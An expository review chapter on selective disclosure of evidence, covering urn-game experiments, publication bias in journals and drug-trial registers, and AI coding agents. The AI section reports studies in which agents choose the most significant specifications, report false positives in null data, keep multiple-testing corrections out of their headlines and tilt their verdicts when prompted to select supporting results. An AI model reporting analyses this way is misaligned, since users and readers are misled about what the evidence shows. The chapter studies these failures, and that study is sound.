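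Di Tillio and colleagues claim that a receiver can gain from selection if she knows the size of the presample. The table shows that, as predicted, three balls chosen from ten gave a perfect receiver more information than three random ones, but the real receivers gained almost nothing from the extra information.

### Receivers correct about two thirds of the way

When the sender had drawn only one ball and it was an A, receivers put the probability of a red urn at 0.82 on average, exactly the value given by Bayes' rule. When the A came from a presample of fifty balls, their average guess fell to 0.64. It should have fallen to 0.50 if every sender selected, or to slightly above 0.50 given that some did not.

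Farina and colleagues therefore compare receivers' guesses with the best possible guesses given the senders they actually faced. When the presample was larger, receivers lowered their guesses for reports of the same quality by about two thirds of the right amount, except with three balls out of ten, where they made four fifths of the correction. Across the six versions, guesses were 5 to 12 percentage points too high. Because correct guesses average to the prior, an excess of 12 points earned the sender about 15 cents a round.

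Suppose the receiver who saw one significant test out of twenty made the same partial correction. If she were naive, her belief would be 0.87, when it should be 0.40. Two thirds of the correction would lower it to 0.56, so she would still adopt a useless treatment. But if the sender had run two hidden trials, each right 70% of the time, the same correction would lower her belief from 0.50 to 0.45, and she would rightly decline. Partial scepticism is enough when the report only just reaches her threshold, but not when selection has made it look strong.

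Farina and colleagues show that the pattern can be explained by a simple model in which some receivers are fully naive and the rest are fully sceptical, in the same proportions in every version. An average guess of 0.64 would result if 44% of receivers said 0.82 and the others said 0.50, or if every receiver corrected a little over halfway from 0.82 to 0.50. A sender who needs receivers to hold a belief of at least 0.7 would persuade 44% of them in the first case and none in the second.

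### Reading silence

The same mistake appears in simpler experiments where the sender can only show what he knows or say nothing. Unravelling should make him reveal everything but the worst result. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence when they did not get repeated feedback. Unravelling failed because senders expected this, correctly on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react.

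Farina and colleagues can compare this mistake with the neglect of selection in the same game. When senders who could have shown everything showed nothing, receivers' guesses were 10 points too high in the one-ball version and 15 points too high in the three-ball version. When senders showed a full set of selected letters, guesses were 5 to 12 points too high. When the evidence was complete, guesses were 5 points too high with one ball and not significantly wrong with three. Silence and selection produced errors of similar size, but receivers in the one-ball version met silence in only a third of rounds, whereas nearly every report consisted of selected letters when the presample was fifty.

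A law that forced senders to fill every slot would still let them choose which balls to show, and Farina and colleagues calculate that even preventing silence would help receivers little. In a simulation of the version with one ball drawn and one shown, compulsory disclosure left the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's guess at 0.32. The correlation rose to 0.34 if receivers also learned to read each letter correctly on average. The rule would stop selective senders from hiding a D, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding an A drawn from a yellow urn.

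Receivers also struggle to draw inferences from a partial report. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment on products with one or two attributes, in which senders disclosed more unfavourable information when the product had two. It explains this by senders' expectation that a receiver who saw only one attribute would become suspicious of the other. Receivers did not become more suspicious.

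Selection neglect is economists' term for the failure to allow for evidence that was not shown. Farina and colleagues cite Benjamin Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020) among the experiments that document it. Most of that research studies people making decisions on their own, with no sender trying to influence them. Such designs help to separate two explanations for receivers' errors in the urn game. Receivers may neglect selection, or they may understand it but misjudge how selfish the sender is.

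### Choosing which bin to open

Researchers can also separate the two explanations by having a computer play the sender. Degan, Li and Xie (2023) did this for some of the receivers in *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence*, which turned the choice between running a trial in Milan or in Copenhagen into a game. The figures below come from a 2019 working paper on the experiment, *Persuasion Bias in Science*.

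Each of two bins held fifty balls of a single colour, red or blue with equal probability. A project was worth one point for each red ball, so it was worth 0, 50 or 100. The sender opened one bin, and the receiver saw its colour and decided whether to carry out the project. If she did, the sender earned 100 points and she gave up a fixed income of 10, 40 or 70 points. The sender chose a bin without knowing either colour for 30 rounds, and for another 30 he secretly learned the colour of one bin before choosing.

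Eighteen senders played with 18 receivers at a laboratory in Montreal, and another 18 receivers played against the computer. Ten points were worth one Canadian dollar, and four of the 60 rounds counted for payment. Participants earned about 25 dollars on average, plus 10 for turning up.

In the predicted equilibrium, the sender opens the bin he knows about if it is red and the other one if it is blue. The economist Christopher Cotton, discussing *Persuasion Bias in Science*, described this as drawing one piece of evidence and then deciding whether to report it or draw another. The sender behaves like a sender with two hidden trials. As with the two cities, his secret knowledge should lower the expected value of a project, from 75 points to 67 if the opened bin is red and from 25 to 0 if it is blue.

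Senders followed this strategy 84% of the time. Once the sender has secret knowledge, a rational receiver should stop accepting two kinds of project, those with a blue bin at a cost of 10 and those with a red bin at a cost of 70. Acceptance should therefore fall from 100% to 0% in each row of the table.

| What the receiver saw | Sender | Accepted when he chose blindly | Accepted when he knew one bin |
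|---|---|---|---|
| Blue bin, cost of 10 | Human | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, cost of 10 | Computer | 88% | 37% |
| Red bin, cost of 70 | Human | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, cost of 70 | Computer | 65% | 46% |

Receivers rejected some projects they should have accepted and accepted others they should have rejected. When human senders chose blindly, receivers turned down about half of the projects with a red bin at a cost of 70, although such projects were worth 75 on average. Calculations in the working paper indicate that moderate risk aversion would not explain this. When the sender could select, receivers accepted nearly as many of these projects, although they should have refused them all. The fall in acceptance was statistically significant in both cases against the computer, but in neither case against human senders.

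Receivers' apparent credulity towards human senders was partly reasonable. The senders departed from the predicted strategy 16% of the time, so a project with a blue bin was worth about 12 points on average, slightly more than its cost of 10. But doubt about the sender's behaviour cannot explain all of the neglect, because receivers still bought 37% of the worthless projects shown by the computer, which never departed from the strategy.

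### Who gains from selection

If receivers were rational, the sender's secret knowledge would help him at a cost of 40. At costs of 10 and 70 it would hurt him, because receivers would trust him less. In the experiment, it never hurt him significantly. The payoffs in the table are adjusted for luck in the colours of the bins, and the receivers' figures combine receivers who faced people with receivers who faced the computer.

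| Cost to the receiver | Sender, choosing blindly | Sender, knowing one bin | Receiver, sender choosing blindly | Receiver, sender knowing one bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.9 | 75.5 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| 40 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| 70 | 29.2 | 33.7 | 69.9 | 68.4 |

As the theory predicts, the sender's knowledge helped receivers at the two lower costs and hurt them at the highest. At a cost of 40, a receiver wants to accept unless both bins are blue. A sender who selects the evidence shows her a red bin whenever there is one, so she benefits even if she has not worked out why. At a cost of 70, she wants to accept only if both bins are red, but she cannot tell from the selected evidence whether one bin is red or both are. Receivers at that cost earned less on average than the 70 points they would have received by refusing every project without looking at the evidence.

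### Practice with the answers shown

In many versions of the urn game, receivers became more sceptical over the 30 rounds. But senders also became more selective, so receivers needed to discount the evidence more as the game went on. The errors reported by Farina and colleagues come from the last 15 rounds, so they persisted even after students had seen the full presample 15 times. Readers of journal articles or company reports have less chance to learn from experience, because they don't routinely see the results that the authors left out.

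The stakes gave students little reason to think hard. Against a sender who always selected, a receiver who wrongly accepted a red bin at a cost of 70 lost an average of 3 points. That was worth about 33 Canadian cents, and only if the round counted for payment. A regulator has more at stake and more time, but she also faces people who select evidence for a living. Farina and colleagues reached similar conclusions in a second experiment with different states, signals and rewards for accuracy, so the urn result does not depend on one particular design.

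In both games, the receiver also knows the prior, the accuracy of each draw and the number of draws, information she would normally lack. Farina and colleagues announced the size of the presample so that they could attribute errors to neglect of selection rather than to wrong guesses about that size. A student who took an A from fifty draws at face value knew there were forty-nine other draws. In the model of Dai and colleagues, the receiver is unsure how many trials the sender could have run.

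The senders also had a fixed number of free draws, so these experiments do not test whether people stop collecting evidence when the results favour them, or whether receivers can protect themselves by demanding enough successes to make a long search too expensive.

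## Controlled experiments with AI agents that analyse data

The students in the urn game chose among draws that the experimenter had made for them, whereas a coding agent produces the results it chooses from. A coding agent is a large language model that can use a computer to open files, write and run code, read the output and decide what to do next. A user gives it data and a question, and minutes later it returns a report with an estimate and a p-value.

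Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, recorded the steps an AI agent took between receiving data and reporting a finding. The data came from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of how a higher minimum wage affected jobs in fast-food restaurants. They ran GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants and asked each time for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify. In 94% of runs, the agent inspected the data within the first tenth of its steps. In 98%, it ran some analysis before writing a script, and in about a quarter, it changed its final script after starting the write-up.

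The two choices that most affected significance were how to measure employment and whether to adjust for the restaurant chain. The agent picked each option at least twice as often, and in one case 12.6 times as often, when that option gave the most significant result. It also seems to have used other criteria, since it chose one employment measure 39% of the time even when another would have given a more significant result. Two other AI models reviewed the analyses and judged 99.5% of them methodologically sound, so a reader who checked a single report would rarely find a fault in it.

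### Selecting without being told to

That request invited a search, but an agent can also select results without searching, like a researcher who plots two outcomes and tests only the one that looks better. For example, it might compare the effect of the minimum wage on teenagers and on adults, then test the effect only in the group where it looks larger.

Even a mild preference distorts the p-value. In an example from Gunsilius and colleagues, an agent reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value, and otherwise reports analysis B. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the agent reports A half of the time. Among those reports, the chance that p is at most u is

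2u − u².

At u = 0.05 this is 9.75%, almost twice the nominal rate, although the agent never looked for a result below 0.05.

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a data set on the behaviour of 100 people and asked whether it contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest significant result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019). If the data set had ten variables, there would be 45 pairs. Even if no variables were related, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be about 58%, treating the pairs as independent. The agent said that it had compared everything, so a careful reader could allow for the search.

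### Compelling findings in data with no effects

To measure false positives, an experimenter needs data in which the right answer is known. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme that helps people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites and measured nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and health, after six and twelve months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the participants and the control variables. In the prompt, the researchers told the agent that the team needed one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study, and asked it to explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

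The second column of the table shows how often the finding had a p-value of 0.05 or less. The third shows how many independent tests would produce a false positive equally often. The last uses the running example's prior of 0.3 and assumes that the agent always reports a significant result when the treatment works, the assumption most favourable to the agent.

| Agent | Significant findings with no true effect | Equivalent independent tests | Highest justified belief after a significant finding |
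|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 15 | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 26 | 0.37 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 41 | 0.33 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 76 | 0.30 |

A receiver who knew only these rates and that the finding was significant would decline in every case. With about a hundred data sets per agent, each rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points, so the gap between Opus and the two OpenAI models is too large to be chance.

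The tests themselves worked properly. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna's programs unchanged on new data that contained no effect, the programs gave false positives 4% to 6% of the time. The excess false positives came from the choice of which test to report.

Simulated data might have provoked unusual behaviour, so they repeated the experiment with data from three published studies, on workplace wellness, mothers' employment and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment among participants in the first two and invented a treatment for the third, so that no effect could exist. Luna reported a significant finding in 97% of these 102 data sets.

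They also ran a version in which the programme did raise employment, by 6.2 percentage points. Luna reported a significant result every time, compared with 98% of the time when there was no effect, so a reader could learn almost nothing from its verdict about whether the programme had an effect. In 12 of 99 data sets, the finding it chose concerned an outcome that the programme had not changed.

### Why the agents' own corrections did not help

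Many of the agents corrected for the large number of tests they had run. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings, typically for more than 300 tests, while Luna corrected 58%.

No agent returned the corrected figure as its p-value. The opening of the written report mentioned it for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the agent, and gave no concrete reason to doubt the result for 31% to 85%. The full report often contained a warning that someone who read only the headline would have missed.

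The agents counted the wrong tests, so moving the corrected figure to the first line would not have solved the problem. A Bonferroni correction guarantees its error rate only if the list of tests is fixed before anyone sees the data and includes everything the analyst might have reported. An agent counts only the tests it happened to run. Suppose it tests one outcome after another, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests so far and stops as soon as the product is below 0.05. With up to twenty independent outcomes and no real effects, it will claim a finding about 17% of the time, even though its count is accurate at each step.

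The agents' counts did vary in this way. On the full restaurant data, Sol counted 26 analyses and multiplied its p-value of 0.027 by that number to get 0.70. On subsets of the same data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194, and in about a quarter to a third of those runs it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Gunsilius and colleagues found 129 distinct analyses across the runs, and multiplying 0.027 by just 38 already gives more than 1. They conclude that Sol's list was too short for a valid correction, although it was long enough to make the finding non-significant.

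The agents also missed real effects because they corrected for multiple testing inconsistently. Sol reported the same analysis on all 49 simulated data sets with a genuine effect, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. With 18 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0028, so a p-value of 0.01 was significant in some runs but not in others. Sol reported 30 of the 49 effects as significant. Under a correction based on replaying the agent, which estimates how much its choice depends on the data, 39 were significant.

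### Pressure and refusal

All the agents in the zero-effect experiment were asked for a finding, so the experiment cannot show what they would have done with a neutral request. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) varied the request in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, a Stanford working paper from February. They gave two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They wrote eight prompts, which differed in how they described the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. Each model ran ten times on every combination of paper and prompt, for a total of 640 sessions.

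With ordinary prompts, both models gave stable estimates from one run to the next. When the prompt openly asked them to p-hack, they refused and called it misconduct. But when a prompt presented much the same search as a legitimate task, both models tried many specifications and reported inflated estimates.

The inflation was also larger in observational studies than in randomised experiments, which fits the models of specification search. In a randomised experiment, the difference between the two groups is an unbiased estimate, and adding control variables usually changes it little. In an observational study, the researcher has to decide whom to compare, over what period and with which controls, and each decision can change the estimate.

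Ten runs can easily miss rare behaviour. If a model p-hacked in 10% of sessions, there would be a 35% chance of seeing no p-hacking in the ten runs for a given paper and prompt. The stable averages are therefore better evidence about typical sessions than about the worst ones.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

A request can change an agent's analysis or only the conclusion it draws. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured these effects separately. They asked Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, to test the hypothesis that more immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 teams of human researchers had already tested on the same survey data. Each agent ran twenty times with each of three prompts. One was neutral, one told the agent that it was a social scientist who believed the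 hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, and one told it to explore defensible analyses and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code: runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex: runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

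For comparison, 8 of 72 human teams declared support, about the same share as the agents with the neutral prompt.

The estimates changed much less than Claude Code's verdicts did. In an average Claude Code run, 18.7% of the estimates were significant in the direction of the hypothesis with the neutral prompt and 26.0% with the instruction to select, a difference that could be due to chance. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that in their setting the bias was in interpretation, not estimation.

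These figures cover every model that an agent ran, including those it did not emphasise. In the disclosure models, they correspond to the presample, and the agent's verdict corresponds to what the sender shows. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run, of which about ten were significant in the hypothesised direction. An agent could therefore support the hypothesis by citing those ten, without changing its analyses.

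The evidence that the estimates stayed the same is also weaker than the evidence that the verdicts changed. When Codex was instructed to select, the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. The instruction would produce such a fall if it had steered Codex's choice of method, and twenty runs are too few to rule that out. Alizadeh and colleagues nevertheless take the fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer that choice.

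### Rules for reaching a verdict

In some runs, the agent stated in advance a rule for judging the hypothesis, such as counting it as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant. Claude Code included such a rule in 11 of 20 plans with the neutral prompt, but in 8 with the instruction to select. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to these missing rules.

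Their own counts suggest that missing rules explain little of the increase in support. With the neutral prompt, two runs supported the hypothesis, and neither was among the 11 runs with a rule. With the instruction to select, 18 of the 20 runs supported the hypothesis, so at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have supported it. If the instruction had only reduced the number of runs with a rule, support would have risen from 2 runs to about 3. The agent must also have written rules that were easier to meet, or applied them differently. In one run, it adopted a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 estimates were in the hypothesised direction. In another, it used a looser count instead of the test that its main specification called for.

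A rule protects the reader only if the agent cannot write it to suit the results. The user could set the rule in the prompt, or a second agent that has not seen the estimates could apply it.

### Many runs of an honest agent

AI agents reach different results even when nobody wants a particular answer. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 Claude Code agents test six hypotheses about trading in a large American stock fund between 2015 and 2024. The agents had the same data and questions, but they differed substantially in how they measured market quality, and so in their results. This variation between analysts is called "nonstandard errors", and ordinary standard errors do not include it.

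Such variation lets a user report results selectively even if the agent never does. With the neutral prompt, Claude Code supported the immigration hypothesis in 10% of runs. A user who ran it twenty times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one supportive report, and could send only that one to the receiver. Each report would be an honest account of its own run. The other nineteen runs would be hidden trials, and the agent that wrote the report the user sent would have no record of them.

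### Three possible causes

An agent might select results because the user told it to find something, because training has made it tend to please users, or because it has its own goal that the result would serve. Lack of skill is a less likely explanation. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers and found them increasingly reliable at rerunning published analyses. Given the original code, both agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' study reproduced every coefficient they could match exactly. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes failing to find the truth from letting something other than the evidence shape a conclusion.

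The best-supported finding is that an instruction can change an agent's verdicts. When Alizadeh and colleagues changed only the prompt, Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18. The same instruction barely affected Codex, so the effect depends on the model.

The tendency to please, usually called sycophancy, is harder to test. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026) that researchers use the word for anything from agreeing with a false claim to overpraising the user or withholding criticism. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), which deals with statistical analysis, separates factual sycophancy from sycophancy of tone. An agent could flatter a user's theory in its prose and still report the correct estimate.

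The stated-belief prompt tested this only indirectly, because it attributed the opinion to the agent, not the user. It had little measurable effect, although an experiment with twenty runs per prompt would usually miss a real rise from 10% to 25%.

Gunsilius and colleagues came closer to a direct test by giving Luna a request from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, who wanted to open a policy brief with the most compelling finding. To please this user, Luna would have had to report that immigration does not reduce support for welfare. Luna compared six outcomes, all with negative estimates, and chose the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It reported that where the immigrant share of the population was ten percentage points higher, support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.012). Luna led with this analysis in 13 of 20 repetitions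 on the full data, and in 11 of 20 when the request came from the anti-immigration side. The user's politics made little difference, and the need for a clear finding seems to have shaped the choice.

An agent that obeys a request for a compelling finding also does what the user wants. To separate obedience from a tendency to please, an experimenter would have to keep the instruction neutral and vary only what the agent knows about the result the user hopes for.

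None of these experiments tests whether agents have goals of their own. Such a test would have to give the agent a stake in the result, for example by making its continued use depend on a positive finding, while the user asked only for an accurate answer. In the economic models the sender gains when the receiver acts, whereas in these experiments the user gains and the agent searches on the user's behalf. Sonnet's behaviour gives a small reason to doubt that it pursues significance for its own sake. It reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, but with the restaurant data it declined to lead with the smallest p-value, explaining that choosing from about thirty results would overstate the evidence. It sometimes recognised the famous study, but its selection did not increase when Gunsilius and colleagues disguised the data.

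### How quickly the results date

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou gave agents political personas and the same immigration data. Of the 17 agents with an anti-immigration persona, 12 found a significant negative effect, and of the 17 with a pro-immigration persona, 9 found a significant positive one. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got almost the same result (13 of 18 and 9 of 19, respectively). When they used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona.

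At least one newer model still selects which results to report. A political persona did not steer Luna, but a request for something compelling did, and the model reported significant findings in 98% of the data sets with no effects.

Gunsilius and colleagues cite an analysis by Queen and Zou in which most published findings about language models disappeared or shrank within 15 months. The three main experiments described here appeared between February and November 2026, and no two used the same models. The successors to Opus 4.6 may not refuse as it did in the experiment by Asher and colleagues, and the rates of 54% to 98% may soon be out of date. Experimenters can rerun the zero-effect test on each new model, because the simulated data are easy to generate and the right answer stays the same.

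## Records from journals, drug trials, AI leaderboards and company experiments

In the urn game and the tests of AI agents, the experimenter could see which results went unreported. In journals, trial registers and leaderboards, researchers have to infer missing results from signs such as too many results just past a threshold, too few null results, or registered trials with no reported outcome.

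### How a bunching test works

A large collection of honestly reported results should contain about as many t-statistics just above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, as just below it, because nothing about a policy or a drug changes at that value. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes checked this in *Methods Matter* (2020), using 21,740 test statistics from 684 articles published in 25 leading economics journals in 2015 and 2018.

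They take the N statistics in a window around 1.96 and count the k that are significant. If each statistic were equally likely to fall on either side, the chance of at least k significant ones would be

Σ (N choose m) / 2^N, summed from m = k to m = N.

One window, from 1.46 to 2.46, contains 1,412 results from studies that used instrumental variables, and 53.9% of them are significant. By the formula, the chance of a share that high is about 0.2%, although the manuscript gives 1.5%.

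The window around the significance threshold of 1.96 should be narrow. Large test statistics are normally rarer than small ones, so a wide window can hide a surplus of significant results. If every true effect were zero, only 28% of honestly reported results between 1.46 and 2.46 would be significant, compared with 40% between 1.76 and 2.16 and 45% between 1.86 and 2.06. In these data, even randomised trials had a surplus once the window was narrow enough.

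Authors and journals can both cause a surplus of results just above 1.96. If every author ran a single analysis and journals rejected half of the insignificant results, two thirds of the published results very close to 1.96 would be significant. An even split doesn't prove that authors reported everything, because a researcher who always reports the best of ten analyses, whatever its p-value, exaggerates his results without creating a jump at 1.96.

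Rounding can also create a false surplus. If an article prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the test statistic appears to be 2, but the unrounded figure could be anywhere between 1 and 5. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes (2022), in a reply also titled *Methods Matter*, report that the economists Kranz and Pütz adjusted for rounding and replicated the original results.

### Four research methods in economics

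Brodeur and colleagues compare randomised trials with three other methods. Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as a pass mark. Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change when a policy affects only one of them. The third method is instrumental variables, which had worried Glaeser.

For the third column of the table, they fitted a curve to the test statistics above 5, where nobody has much to gain from searching, and used it to predict how many should lie between 1.96 and 2.58. The last column comes from a separate model of publication.

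| Method | Significant results per 100 insignificant ones, between 1.76 and 2.16 | Results between 1.96 and 2.58, compared with the prediction | How many times as likely a significant result is to appear in print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variables | 118 | 30% more | 4.7 |
| Difference-in-differences | 125 | 6% more | 4.2 |
| Regression discontinuity | 103 | Fewer | 2.8 |
| Randomised trials | Under 100 | 6.5% more | 1.9 |

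The evidence is most consistent for instrumental variables. Near the significance threshold, results from this method were about ten percentage points more likely to be significant than results from randomised trials. The gap was still seven or eight points after Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for differences between fields and journals. For difference-in-differences, the same adjustment left a gap of about five points, which could be due to chance.

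Economists measure an instrument's strength with the F-statistic, which by convention should be above 10. Published F-statistics show a similar pattern, clustering just above 10, and the bunching of the main results is worst where the instruments are weak. There is much less bunching when researchers use instrumental variables within a randomised trial to allow for people who did not follow their assigned treatment, so the method does not produce bunching by itself.

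The jump at 1.96 also understates how strongly significance affects publication, because economists also favor results that reach only the 10% level. In studies using instrumental variables, these results are an estimated 3.5 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, and results at the 5% level are 5.2 times as likely. Comparing results on either side of 1.96 captures only the difference between these two figures.

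Economics may still do better than neighbouring fields. Across all four methods, economics had 1.1 results just above the threshold for every one just below it, while earlier studies of political science and sociology found more than two. But those studies covered articles from 1995 to 2007 and were not limited to the same four methods.

### Missing null results in political science

Selection can also leave a literature with fewer null results than its studies should have produced. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used a language model to classify the abstracts of 39,820 statistical articles in political science published between 2010 and 2024. In validation tests, the model missed fewer features of the articles than trained graduate students did. The model classified 94% of the abstracts as reporting at least one significant result,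 18% as reporting at least one null result, and 1.7% as reporting only null results.

To estimate how many null results there should have been, Briggs and colleagues assume that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true and that their tests have an average power of 25%. The expected share of null results is then

1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.80.

If a study runs five independent tests, each with a 20% chance of a significant result, it has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of finding nothing significant. The model assumes that every study with a significant result reports one in a published abstract. To match the observed abstracts, a study with no significant results must have only a 3.8% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. A study with a significant result is therefore about 26 times as likely to report one in a published abstract as a study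 without any is to report a null result there.

This ratio depends heavily on the assumptions. The same method gives about 220 to one if each study ran a single test, but seven to one if each ran ten. With five tests and power of 50%, the ratio would be about five to one. Some of the null results that seem missing may also appear in the body of an article but not in its abstract. The gap between expected and observed null results is large under all of these assumptions, but its exact size is unknown.

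The share of abstracts with only null results hardly changed over the fifteen years, even though preregistration became more common. Among preregistered studies, 6.3% of abstracts had only null results and 39% mentioned at least one. Preregistration may not have caused the difference from other studies, because researchers who choose to preregister may already be more willing to report null results.

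In a registered report, the journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison from psychology in which 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary articles had significant results. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses, but the size of the gap suggests that ordinary articles leave out many null results.

### Authors or editors

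For 279 of the articles in their sample, Brodeur and colleagues found a working paper released before the article was submitted to the journal. The test statistics had almost the same distribution in the working papers as in the published versions. Peer review therefore did little to add or remove bunching in the published articles, but this comparison leaves out articles the journals rejected.

*Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023) uses confidential data on journal submissions. According to Briggs and colleagues' summary, the manuscripts already showed bunching when submitted, and peer review had little effect on it. They also cite a study of a programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. In that study, null results were less likely to be published, largely because the researchers never wrote them up.

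Much of the selection therefore seems to happen before an editor sees the paper. But authors who expect editors to reject null results have a reason not to submit them, so the journals' preferences may still be the cause. Published results cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether an author searched deliberately. Brodeur and colleagues say their results are not evidence of dishonesty by individual researchers.

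### From phase 2 to phase 3

Drug companies usually run a small phase 2 trial before they pay for a large phase 3 trial. In 2020 the economists Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani compared the results of both phases in the American trial register. They found that significant results were more common in phase 3, which could look like p-hacking, since companies have more at stake when they are close to approval.

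But companies also drop drugs that do badly in phase 2, which raises the share of favourable results in later trials even if the companies report everything. In the running example, 42% of first trials come out favourable. If the company runs a second trial only when the first was favourable, the chance that the treatment works has risen to 0.5 by then, so 50% of second trials come out favourable.

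Adda and colleagues linked each drug's trials across the two phases to allow for this. Medical Xpress (2020) gives both the actual share of phase 3 results that were significant and the share expected if companies had done nothing except drop unpromising drugs.

| Sponsor | Predicted share of significant results in phase 3 | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 65% | 68% |
| Small companies | 57% | 76% |

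Dropping weak drugs explains almost all of the rise for large companies, but not for small ones. Suppose withholding results accounts for the rest of the rise at small companies. Of every 100 trials, 57 would be significant and 43 would not, and the companies would have to withhold about 25 of those 43 for 76% of reported results to be significant. Large companies would have to withhold only about 4 of 35 nonsignificant results. The 57% predicted for small companies could also be wrong if their drugs differ in ways the register does not record.

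The frequency of small companies' results jumps at the 5% threshold, but neither group has a spike just above it. Slow p-hacking would produce a spike, because it moves results from just below the threshold to just above. Withholding insignificant results would produce a jump without a spike, so the pattern fits missing trials better than adjusted analyses. Ottaviani credits registration for the absence of a spike. This is plausible, because registering a main outcome in advance gives a company less room to switch to another, but the study has no comparison group of unregistered trials.

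### Registered trials without results

A trial register also lets outsiders count the missing results. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (40.9%) and at any time for 2,686 (63.8%), which left 1,523 with no results. Dai and colleagues also report 40.9% but give the count as 722, apparently because they dropped a digit.

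Trials with an industry sponsor reported results on time more often than others, 50% compared with 34%, according to Fierce Biotech's *More than half of clinical trials still hidden from public view*. The US government's own trials had the lowest rate, 31.4%. If sponsors withheld results mainly to protect sales, companies should have had the worst record. Sponsors with many registered trials were far more likely to report than those with few, perhaps because they have staff who handle it, so many missing results may reflect neglect. But deliberate withholding would be expected among overdue trials, and companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave those unreported.

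Results missing from the register may also have appeared elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, but 81% had results reported somewhere within five years, usually in a journal article.

According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that very probably fall under the law have no results in the register, compared with 36.2% in the earlier analysis by DeVito and colleagues. The two analyses may have defined the covered trials differently, so the fall may not be a real improvement. On 30 March 2026, the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. Citeline's *The FDA and Trial Results* cautions that some of these trials may have had valid permission to delay, or results still under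 review. The FDA's commissioner accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, but the agency's count cannot confirm this because it does not include what the missing trials found.

Widespread late reporting also makes a missing result harder to interpret. Suppose a company in the running example registers two trials and reports one favourable result. If only unfavourable results go missing, the receiver can assume that the other trial failed, and her belief returns to 0.3. If 30% of favourable results go missing too, her belief should be 0.39, so companies that withhold failures on purpose benefit from other sponsors' carelessness.

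### One question, many analysts

Many-analyst studies measure how much freedom researchers have in analyzing a single data set by giving many teams the same data and question.

*Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty* (Breznau et al., 2022) reports the immigration study whose data researchers later gave to AI agents. The 73 human teams reported effects of immigration on support for social policy that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. A reader who knows the main choices behind an estimate may therefore be unable to predict how another reasonable analysis would change it.

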